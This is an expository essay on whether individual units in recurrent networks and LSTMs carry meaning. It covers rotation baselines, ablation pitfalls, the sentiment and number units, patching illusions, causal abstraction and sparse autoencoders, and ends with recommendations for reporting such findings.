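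Averaging the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy doesn't prove that their units match, because wide networks tolerate noise in their weights. Earlier work had seemed to show that wide networks share units, since researchers could pair the units of two networks and then average them successfully. But Brown and colleagues found that widening the networks also helped when they averaged without pairing, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Sharing the early layers had a clearer effect, as the units in a second network's later layers matched considerably better when it inherited two frozen blocks from the first.

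Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, paired the units of two trained networks, then gradually rotated the axes of one towards a random basis and repeated the pairing at each stage. The correlation between paired units fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures or had learned from different sets of images. They conclude that networks converge on similar, though not identical, axes.

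Khosla and Williams use nearly the same score as Brown and colleagues. For two networks of equal width, it is the average correlation between units after the best one-to-one pairing. The main difference is the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two trained networks score 0.4, or 0.3 after a rotation, and two untrained networks score 0.5. Brown and colleagues would be right that 0.4 is far from 1 and lower than the untrained score, and Khosla and Williams would be right that it is higher than the rotated score.

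The rotated baseline is a better test than the untrained baseline of whether the axes of two runs are related, because rotation changes only the axes. Untrained networks differ from trained ones in other ways that affect the matching score, including how strongly their units correlate with one another. If rotation lowers the score, the two sets of axes aren't independent, but we would need a score close to 1 to say that the runs have the same units.

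Whether the same holds for recurrent networks remains open. The main comparisons by Maheswaranathan and colleagues and by Qian and Pehlevan can't settle it, since their results don't change when a hidden state is rotated. One could test this by training recurrent networks from different random seeds, giving them the same sequences, and comparing the matching score before and after rotating one network's hidden state. With tanh, the test should pair units by absolute correlation, since a unit's sign is arbitrary.

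Linear networks trained by plain gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights would be a useful control. Training doesn't favour any axes in these networks, so on average a random rotation shouldn't change their score. If rotation lowered the score for tanh networks but not for linear ones, that would be direct evidence that the nonlinearity makes similar units appear in different runs.

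## What switching off a single unit shows

Correlations between units describe networks running normally. People who think single units matter usually point to interventions instead. They switch a unit off, see the output change as they expected, and conclude that the unit had the function they proposed. We can check this reasoning on the two-unit linear model, where we know exactly what both units do.

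### Ablating the two-unit model

The model again receives an input of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards. Each ablation holds unit 2 at zero at every step.

| Intervention | Output at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, in any version | 2.5 | 2.05 | 1.745 |
| Unit 2 at zero, as first written | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Unit 2 at zero, sum and difference | 2.25 | 1.575 | 1.1025 |
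| Unit 2 at zero, sum and old unit 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.43 |
| Mode with decay 0.5 removed, in any version | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 |

In the first version, only the slow memory is left. In the sum-and-difference version, holding the difference at zero forces the two memories to be equal, so the state (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5). The result also depends on how long we hold it there. If we set the difference to zero only at the first step, the later outputs are 1.725 and 1.4025, because the two memories become unequal again.

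The fourth row poses the most difficulty for claims about single units. Unit 1 now stores the sum of the two memories, while unit 2 stores what it did in the first version. With nothing switched off, unit 2's activity is 1, 0.5, 0.25 in both versions, but switching it off lowers the output in one and raises it in the other. In the first version, the slow memory stays at 2 when unit 2 goes to zero. In the new version, the sum stays at 3, so the slow memory has to rise to 3 to make up the difference.

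An ablation is therefore well-defined only if we specify what stays fixed while the unit changes. By default, whatever the other units happen to store stays fixed. If we instead remove a mode, the other mode stays fixed. The model's dynamics determine both modes, so the result is the same in every version.

This problem mostly goes away in an LSTM, because we can rewrite its hidden state only by reordering the units or flipping their signs. Neither change alters the effect of setting a unit to zero, so for typical weights that effect doesn't depend on how we write the LSTM down. But we still have to decide what "off" means. Zeroing an entry of the memory vector also zeroes the matching hidden entry, whereas zeroing only the hidden entry leaves the memory intact.

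The replacement value matters too. Suppose the first version of the linear model receives an input of 1 at every step. Units 1 and 2 settle at 20 and 2, and the output settles at 21. If we hold unit 2 at zero, the output settles at 20. If we hold it at its mean over the settled run, nothing changes, so a unit that contributes a constant amount looks useless. If we hold it at −2, the value it settles at when the input is always −1, the output settles at 19. This last method is called activation patching or resample ablation. Its advantage is that the unit takes a value it has on some input, although the combination with the other units' values may never occur.

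### Cells for quotes and line length

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux source code, then coloured each character of a text by the value of a single memory cell. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly until the next line began. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. During training, error signals travelled back at most 100 characters, but the quote cell kept track of a quotation of about 230, so it had generalised beyond the distance those signals covered.

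In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy estimated that about 5 per cent of cells had learned something interpretable. He also called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) also found it hard to draw definite conclusions from inspecting single cells, and harder still in larger networks.

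Karpathy and colleagues identified these cells by looking at their activity, without switching any of them off. But two units with identical activity can have opposite effects on the output, as the linear example shows. The coloured text shows that we can tell from one cell whether the network is inside a quotation, but not that the network's predictions depend on that cell.

They didn't look at random directions or rotated axes either. An LSTM with three layers of 512 cells has 1,536 cells, and with that many axes, a few might seem meaningful in any basis. An easy way to check would be to colour the same text by 1,536 rotated axes and count the readable ones. I would guess fewer rotated axes than cells are readable, given how sharply some of these cells switch, but nobody can tell from the published examples.

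### The sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues did intervene on a multiplicative LSTM, which they had trained to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. This LSTM variant's hidden units can be reordered and flipped in the same way. A threshold on one of its 4,096 units classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all of them. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

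They then held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1. Every sample generated at −1 contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

This is good evidence that the unit can influence what the model writes. But Radford and colleagues didn't try steering the model along random directions, rotated axes, or a direction fitted to sentiment across many units, so the result doesn't show that the unit's axis is better than other directions. They also didn't test whether the model needs the unit.

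Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the claim that the sentiment unit holds nearly all the model's information about sentiment. They trained classifiers on the model's final state using all the units, only the sentiment unit, or every unit except that one. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Units available to the classifier | Film sentences (SST) | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
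|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

On the full film reviews, adding the other 4,095 units to the sentiment unit gains 0.82 points, and adding the sentiment unit to the others gains only 0.51. A small gain doesn't show that the added units hold little information, because the same information can also be in the units already included. If it did, as Radford and colleagues' reasoning assumes, the sentiment unit would hold even less than the others.

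Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment unit on the film sentences. This shows that sentiment is spread widely across the units, but each set had a hundred fitted weights and the sentiment unit had only one. The comparison also doesn't test whether individual units are special compared with other directions, because they chose random units and not random directions.

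Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the inputs of a classifier and retrained the classifier, while the language model ran as before. Ablating the unit in the language model could give a different result. Suppose two units always hold the same number and the output is their average. Zeroing one unit halves the output, but if we delete it and refit the readout, we lose nothing. Their experiment is of the second kind, so it shows where someone could read sentiment, but not which units the model uses to generate text.

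Their own copy of the model also developed a strong sentiment unit, with the opposite sign to the original, and they report that a reproduction by Nvidia did the same. The sign is arbitrary in an LSTM, so these results don't conflict. Three models is a small sample, but it provides some evidence that the role reappears when the network is trained again.

The unit's role is less clear. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film sentence, the accuracy of a classifier that used the final values of all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text scored 89.13 per cent on the altered sentences. This suggests that the final state depends heavily on the last word or two. They tested all the units together, but the result is a reason to be careful about treating one unit's final value as the sentiment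 of the whole review. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

### The number units

The strongest case for single units comes from grammar. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", not the nearer noun, "car". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, does this. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb form, using 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

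Only two units, 776 and 988, repeatedly brought accuracy down to around chance on the harder sentences when switched off individually. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the drop was under 10 per cent.

| Example | Intact | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
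| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Lakretz and colleagues call unit 776 the plural unit and unit 988 the singular unit. With 600 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy is at most about 2 percentage points, so losses of over 30 points can't be due to chance, even after picking the worst two of 1,300 units.

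They also worked out how the units track grammatical number. When the subject arrives, the unit's input gate opens and lets in the subject's number. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays open until the verb, so the nouns in between can't overwrite the stored value. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its unusually strong weights push the number units' forget gates open and their input gates shut. The number units' own weights favour either singular or plural verbs. These findings fit the ablation results, and most of them don't depend on the ablations.

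The controls were other single units and, for groups of units, 1,000 random groups of the same size. They didn't include random or rotated directions, but I think the result is still evidence that grammatical number lines up with individual units. If the second layer stored number along a direction unrelated to its 650 axes, the best-aligned axis would typically have a cosine of only about 0.13 with that direction, so zeroing that unit would remove about 2 per cent of the signal at each step. It's hard to see how that would take accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent. This estimate treats the effect as linear, so a rotated control would still be worth running, but I would expect it to confirm the alignment.

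Radford and colleagues had suggested that an LSTM's unit-by-unit gates may encourage features to align with single units. To make a verb agree with its subject, the model has to keep the subject's number unchanged while it reads the words between them. If one unit stores the number, only that unit's gates have to preserve it, whereas fifty units sharing it would all have to stop updating at once and couldn't store much else in the meantime.

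Even here, zero isn't a neutral value. If a unit is strongly negative for singular subjects and close to zero for plural ones, zeroing it marks the subject as plural rather than erasing its number. That would explain why zeroing the singular unit hurts performance only on sentences with singular subjects.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the work with 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each network's units by how much damage zeroing each one alone caused, then zeroed the top one, the top two, and so on. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were zeroed, and no network needed more than three. Grammatical gender was similarly concentrated, with accuracy close to chance after three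 units were zeroed.

Nineteen of the 20 networks stored number with the same pattern of gates. This is better evidence that separately trained networks develop units with the same role than we have for any other unit in this section. But seven of those networks used a unit that was positive for one number and negative for the other, while the rest had units specialised for one number, as in English. So the claim that a network has a long-range number unit generalises across networks more reliably than a precise description of what the unit does.

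The finding also led to the prediction that, if only a few units can carry number over a distance, the network should fail when it has to remember two subjects at once, as in "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The Italian network scored below chance on the inner verb in such sentences, whereas human readers made more errors there but stayed above chance. Because the explanation correctly predicted new mistakes, it deserves more confidence than if it only accounted for the ablations it came from.

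### Selective units and spare copies

A unit can respond very selectively to something without being important to the network's performance. Maheswaranathan and colleagues cite *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) as suggesting that easily interpreted units, such as those that prefer one class of image, matter no more to performance than others. They add that we may misunderstand recurrent networks if we look only at these units. Donnelly and Roegiest cite the same paper for the stronger suspicion that relying on interpretable units may be a sign of overfitting.

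This objection is strongest against Karpathy and colleagues, who chose cells by how their activity looked. It is weaker against the sentiment unit, which Radford and colleagues found because it was useful to a classifier and only then tried to manipulate. It has little force against the number units, because Lakretz and colleagues first found units whose ablation hurt performance and then examined their activity. Selectivity can't substitute for an ablation, but an important unit can also be selective.

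The opposite mistake is to conclude from a harmless ablation that a unit does nothing. Suppose a network has to output a positive number x. Unit 1 holds x, a later unit 2 holds ReLU(x − unit 1), and the output is their sum. With x = 3, the units hold 3 and 0. If we zero unit 1, unit 2 becomes 3 and the output is still 3. If we zero unit 2 instead, nothing changes. Only zeroing both changes the output, to 0, and reveals that the network relied on either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites research that found this kind of backup behaviour in large language models, where a normally inactive component takes over when another is ablated.

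In a milder case from the number experiments, zeroing either number unit hardly affected accuracy on easy sentences like "the boys greet", even though these also depend on number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units in the English network that store number but switch to the number of each new noun. Zeroing these ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than zeroing random groups of ten did. The single-unit ablations had missed them, so a search that zeroes one unit at a time will tend to find functions that only one unit performs.

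### Patching a direction that does nothing

If single units are too narrow, we could intervene on directions instead. To patch one direction, we run the model on input B but replace the part of the activity along that direction with its value on input A. For a direction v of length 1, the new activity is

b + (v · a − v · b) v

where a and b are the activities on the two inputs. If the output changes to what A would have produced, it is tempting to say that v carries the difference between them.

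Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Imagine two coordinates. The first differs between the inputs, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second does affect the output, but is always zero. Then a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and the output, which equals the second coordinate, is 0 in both cases. Patching either coordinate alone changes nothing. But if we patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), the new activity is

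(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

and the output jumps to 1. The diagonal borrows its information from the coordinate that nothing reads, and its influence from the one that never varies. The patch has opened a path that the model doesn't use.

They found this in transformers. In one task, the model had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Using gradient descent, they found a direction inside one layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream and confirmed its role with further experiments, so they don't reject patching in general, but they ask for evidence beyond the change in output.

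One could also describe the same example as two parts whose effects cancel. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the activities are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), and the output is proportional to the difference between the two new coordinates. Each coordinate now carries the information and affects the output, but their effects cancel unless someone patches only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent. However, their results suggest that a direction of this kind exists in nearly every layer between two communicating components, and they think it implausible that so many layers really contain such cancelling pairs.

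In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that some good explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The rotated example makes me sympathetic to the first point, because whether we call the diagonal an illusion depends on which pair of axes we treat as the real parts. It also shows that single units can have the same problem, since the misleading direction in the rotated version is a unit.

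In a recurrent model, a direction that doesn't affect the current output may still affect the output several steps later. In a minimal linear model, every direction eventually affects some output, so the illusion can't occur in its pure form if we follow the outputs for long enough. This guarantee doesn't hold for trained networks with spare units.

### Comparing units with subspaces

We can also remove directions from the weights of a recurrent network, as Dräger did with couplings in Schur coordinates. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, looked for the directions whose removal matters most. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on each of two tasks, generating sine waves and adding up whichever of two inputs a cue selected. To remove a direction a, they changed the recurrent matrix W to

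W − a (aᵀ W)

so that the recurrent input could no longer push the state along a. At many points along the network's usual paths, they looked for the direction whose removal moved the next state furthest, then combined the results into one ranked list.

Keeping the top 15 directions was enough to hold the error to at most four times that of the full network on the selection task, and the top 29 were enough for the sine waves. That is a fairly generous limit. When directions were ranked by how much of the weight matrix they accounted for, two example networks needed 88 and 86 to meet it.

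Ranking directions by their weights also gave an odd result in one network. Keeping the first 60 directions preserved the correct choices on two kinds of trial, but adding the 61st made the network give the same answer on both. The effect of a direction depended on which others were present, much as the effect of ablating unit 2 in the linear model depended on what unit 1 stored.

A short calculation helps explain why so few directions are enough. If r is the list of tanh outputs, the recurrent input is Wr, and removing direction a moves the next state by an amount proportional to |a · Wr|. The most damaging direction at any point is therefore the direction of the recurrent input. The ranked list contains the main directions of that input during the task, and Krause and colleagues report that fewer than ten dimensions account for over 95 per cent of the variance in the networks' activity.

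The same formula lets us compare directions with units. If a is the axis of a single unit, removing it cuts off that unit's recurrent input. When the recurrent input is spread evenly over 100 units, this moves the next state only a tenth as far as removing the best direction. We should expect this difference, because we chose the direction for its effect but did not choose the unit that way. A fairer test would compare the effect of removing the 15 most damaging units with that of removing the 15 most damaging axes from each of many random rotations. If removing the units did more damage, the network's computation would be aligned with its units, even if removing some other set of 15 directions did more damage still.

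## Which claims about units survive

Rotating the axes works as a control because it changes some facts about a network, such as which 15 units do the most damage when removed, but not others, such as its decay rates. The table sorts common claims by the broadest class of changes to the hidden state under which they stay true. In every row except the last, "unit 7" refers to the same unit even after we renumber it.

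| Claim | Widest change that preserves it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model has eight fixed points | Any smooth invertible map | The map pairs each fixed point with exactly one new one |
| One memory loses a tenth of its value per step | Any invertible matrix | A and TAT⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues |
| A weighted sum of the units gives the subject's number | Any invertible matrix | New weights can undo T |
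| A two-dimensional subspace carries the number | Any invertible matrix | T moves the subspace along with the states and keeps its dimension |
| Two states are at right angles, or 3 apart | Rotation | Stretching changes angles and distances |
| Three principal components explain 90 per cent of the variance | Rotation | Stretching an axis raises the variance along it |
| Unit 7 responds only to plural subjects | Signed permutation | Mixing adds other units' responses |
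| Few units are active at once | Signed permutation | A 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) |
| Zeroing unit 7 ruins verb agreement | Signed permutation | Mixing changes what stays fixed during the ablation |
| Unit 7 is positive for plurals | Reordering | A sign flip makes it negative |
| The plural unit is number 7 | None | Renumbering changes it |

The decoding row assumes that we fit the weighted sum without restrictions. If we penalise large decoder weights, information becomes harder to decode in a basis that stores it at a small scale. Principal components depend on scale even more directly. When the two-unit model receives independent random inputs, its first principal component lies about 10 degrees from the axis of unit 1. If we make unit 2 ten times larger and adjust the weights to keep the outputs the same, the first component lies about 16 degrees from the axis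 of unit 2.

A claim is a fact about a model if it stays true under every transformation the architecture allows, and claims about units can pass this test when geometric claims fail it. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network leaves a selective unit selective, and ablating it to zero has the same effect. But rescaling can change the angles between states. The states (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart, and multiplying the second unit's activation by ten makes them 84 degrees apart. So in a ReLU network, "this unit responds only to plurals" is better defined than "these two states are nearly at right angles", even though the second claim seems to depend less on the choice of axes.

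### One claim in three architectures

The claim "unit 7 stores the subject's number" can be a fact about a plain tanh network with typical weights. Suppose unit 7 feeds itself with a weight of 2 and receives no other input between the subject and the verb. Since tanh(2 × 0.957) is about 0.957, the unit can hold 0.957 for a plural subject and −0.957 for a singular one until the verb. Every equivalent network of the same size has a unit that does this with the same weight to itself, though that unit may have a different index and may be positive for singular subjects instead.

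In an LSTM, a claim about what a unit stores has to specify the memory vector or the hidden vector, because a memory entry can hold the subject's grammatical number while the output gate keeps it out of the hidden vector. Claims about gates are more robust than claims about values, because flipping a unit's sign doesn't change its gates. For example, "the forget gate stays open from the subject to the verb" holds in every version of the LSTM that we can reach by a change of basis, though an LSTM with very different units might still behave identically.

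In a linear recurrence with a full update matrix, the claim about unit 7 is true in some versions of the model and false in others. The claim that could hold in all of them is that some weighted sum of the state gives the subject's number and that a mode preserves it, say at 99 per cent per word. Even this can be false. If plural nouns add 1 to the mode and singular nouns subtract 1, then after "the boys near the car" it holds 0.97 − 1 = −0.03, which indicates a singular subject. The mode stores a fading total over all the nouns, whatever basis is used. To store the subject's number, the model needs an earlier layer that marks the subject, or a step size that depends on the input, as in Mamba, so that "car" hardly changes the state.

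### When every map counts

Researchers can look for a number in any coordinates of a network's state, not just in single units, but with enough freedom in choosing the coordinates, every explanation fits. This is a problem in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose an invertible map from the network's state to new coordinates and assign some of these to a variable in the algorithm. They then replace the values of those coordinates with their values from another input and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They often train the map to make the output match the algorithm's as often as possible.

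Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be anything. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state produces each possible output.
- We can divide up the network's neurons in an order that matches the algorithm's steps.
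- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a state that identifies its input contains everything an algorithm could compute from that input. A flexible enough map can assign each state whatever values the algorithm requires, and can send each new combination of values to a state with the right output. Sutter and colleagues themselves compare this to extreme overfitting.

They leave recurrent models to future work, though we can unroll such a model into one layer per time step. The second assumption is then the doubtful one. If a network remembers only whether the number of 1s so far is odd, the inputs 1 and 111 lead to the same state, and no map can recover the number of 1s from it. However, trained networks seldom give different inputs exactly the same state, and a flexible map can use tiny differences between states to tell the inputs apart.

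Sutter and colleagues compared three increasingly general kinds of map: single units, rotations, and trained non-linear maps. In one task, language models from the Pythia family had to name the recipient when one of two people gave something to the other. The proposed algorithm had a single variable, the order in which the names appeared. The non-linear map gave a nearly perfect match between this algorithm and untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because untrained models can't do the task. With rotations, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

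On another task, the non-linear map matched an untrained feedforward network in over 80 per cent of cases. But one proposed algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small, so a match that exists in theory can be hard to find. The map also failed to match the language models when the test sentences used names it hadn't seen in training.

### Position stored as magnitude

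Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but it can miss a code that a network uses. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The hidden state has to contain the whole sequence at the end of the input. The smallest networks repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, and those with 128 units or more made almost no errors.

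To find where each symbol was stored, they trained a rotation and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position. They then swapped the values on the axes for some positions between two inputs and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with those symbols swapped. They also tried subspaces that each held a pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the percentage of interventions that worked.

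| Where the intervention assumes a symbol is stored | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A magnitude for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The idea for the last row came from looking at the gates in a 64-unit network, which closed gradually and all together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale. Suppose the symbol a is (1, 0), the symbol b is (0, 1), and the network shrinks the second symbol to a tenth. The sequences bb, ba, ab and aa become (0, 1.1), (0.1, 1), (1, 0.1) and (1.1, 0). These four points lie on a straight line in that order, and the second symbol alternates between b and a along it, so no weighted sum with a single threshold can separate the sequences that end in a from those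 that end in b. But once the network has output the first symbol, it can subtract that symbol's vector, and the remainder identifies the second.

Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. Their intervention adds the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position. For 64 units it has 2,176 fitted numbers, close to the 2,016 degrees of freedom of a rotation, so the greater flexibility of a non-linear method probably isn't the only reason it works, though it does have the advantage of being told which symbol to remove. When they stopped the scale from shrinking exponentially, the intervention worked only 21 per cent of the time.

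In the largest networks, which have 1,024 units, the gates close sharply and different units freeze at different positions, so particular units do store particular positions. The magnitude intervention still works 94 per cent of the time in these networks, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that a network uses the code the intervention assumes. The evidence also comes from a single toy task and one architecture, and an onion representation is only useful to a network that reads its memory in order.

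### Where to draw the line

Philosophers of mind have long known a version of this problem, which is that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if any mapping counts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example of how little causal tests alone can settle. A circuit checks whether two comparisons, each between a pair of bits, have the same result. We can describe it with the variables "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", or with "the first pair is equal" and "the answer". Either set of variables can be calculated from the other, and interventions on one set can be translated into interventions on the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the same property to transfer an explanation to a rewritten version of a model.

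Geiger and colleagues suggest judging maps by how well they generalise and predict. By that standard, the language-model map that failed on new names is a poor explanation, and the onion intervention, which worked on new sequences, is a better one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear codes. This leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement.

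Another proposal, from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), defines a representation using linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so they can't amplify a faint trace into a major variable. But this limit depends on the scale of the network's units. In a ReLU network, we could scale up the unit that holds the trace and scale down its outgoing weights by the same factor, which would satisfy the limit without changing the outputs.

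Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Suppose it holds −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another direction, which controls the verb, holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The states for the two words are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). If we patch the first with the second along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), we get

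(−2, −1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if gender controls the verb's number, which is false. If the added neuron held −1 and 1 instead, the patch would reach only (0, 0). A linear map that can stretch as well as rotate removes this obstacle. In real models, the paper reports finding such features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The diagonal patch resembles Makelov and colleagues' illusion, except that the verb direction is one the model normally uses, and the patch joins two unrelated concepts.

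In recurrent models, a further restriction is easy to add. A map used to identify a lasting variable should be the same at every step, as a change of basis is, whereas the maps in the theorem can differ from layer to layer. Requiring a single map, testing it on new inputs and repeating the procedure on an untrained network would rule out many of the empty matches, though probably not a parasite feature. Ruling out a parasite feature requires a separate check that the model itself connects the input to the direction that changes the output.

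### Modes, subspaces and sparse features

If single units fail these tests, modes are the safest replacement in a linear model or close to a fixed point. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to read several binary vectors and continue the sequence by a fixed linear rule. They predicted that the state would have a subspace for each stored vector, and that the network would copy the contents of each subspace to the next at every step. In all but one of the settings where the networks learned the task well, the eigenvalue angles differed from the prediction by an average of about 0.01 or less across 20 training runs per setting.

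But modes don't always determine the axes. If the rule repeats a sequence of vectors with d entries each, every eigenvalue on the conveyor belt occurs d times, so the modes determine subspaces but not directions within them. Karuvally and colleagues calculate a readable basis from the weights and call it privileged. This basis may well help a reader, but they choose it after training and don't show that its axes play a different role in the network from other axes.

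Sparse autoencoders are a more ambitious replacement because they could in principle supply meaningful axes where the architecture supplies none. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training penalises squared errors, so if we rotate the states, the best dictionary rotates with them. But stretching the states can change the dictionary, so two equivalent versions of a linear recurrence could have different features.

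The features also vary when only the dictionary's random starting weights change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared between runs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a transformer. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activity rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

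Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as repeated if another dictionary had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10 per cent in almost none. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the model's predictions. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), because the two papers differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule. *Stable and Steerable* counts a feature as shared only if both the weights that detect it and the weights that write it match.

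The unstable features were again a basis problem. Individual features rarely recurred across runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but divided up the plane differently in each run. Stable features largely disappeared on an untrained GPT-2, yet automatic methods could still find plausible descriptions for the features, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

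For recurrent models, it matters which vector the dictionary describes. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trains a dictionary on Mamba's residual stream. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) works on the recurrent state itself in Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. It gives every dictionary entry the same form as the model's writes to the state, so that an entry can replace one of those writes.

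At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, using the entry kept a small language model's predictions closer to the originals than writing nothing did. The figure for Mamba-2 was 88.1 per cent. Writing nothing is a fairly weak baseline, though, and in a larger model the entries beat it only 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the entries matched between runs at a cosine above 0.9, a much stricter threshold than Gerasimov and colleagues' 0.7. Young sorts the entries into those that closely resemble one of the model's own writes and those that don't, and the sizes of these two groups varied by only 4 to 12 per cent between runs. But the groups did about equally well in the replacement test, so resembling a write isn't what makes an entry useful. Each comparison used dictionaries for the same trained model, so none of these studies shows whether features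 recur when the recurrent model is retrained.

### What to report about a unit

Most of the disputes over particular units would be easier to settle if the original reports had included a few more details:

- Name the vector the unit belongs to, and the transformations that the architecture allows.
- Say how many units you searched and how you chose this one, and test it on inputs that you didn't use for the search.
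- Run the same search on randomly rotated axes and on an untrained network. If the best rotated axis does as well as the unit, report a direction or a subspace.
- For an ablation, give the replacement value, the time steps, and what stayed fixed. Try groups of units as well, in case one backs up another.
- Retrain the model from several random starts, and give the rule and threshold for matching units between runs.
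- Report the settings in which the finding failed. Young's list of four failures, including the larger model, is a good example.

A careful version of the claim about unit 7, with invented numbers, might read: "In 17 of 20 LSTMs, one memory entry distinguishes singular from plural subjects until the verb. Replacing its value with the one from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and holding it there, switches the verb between singular and plural in 80 per cent of new sentences, compared with 15 per cent for the best of 650 rotated axes."
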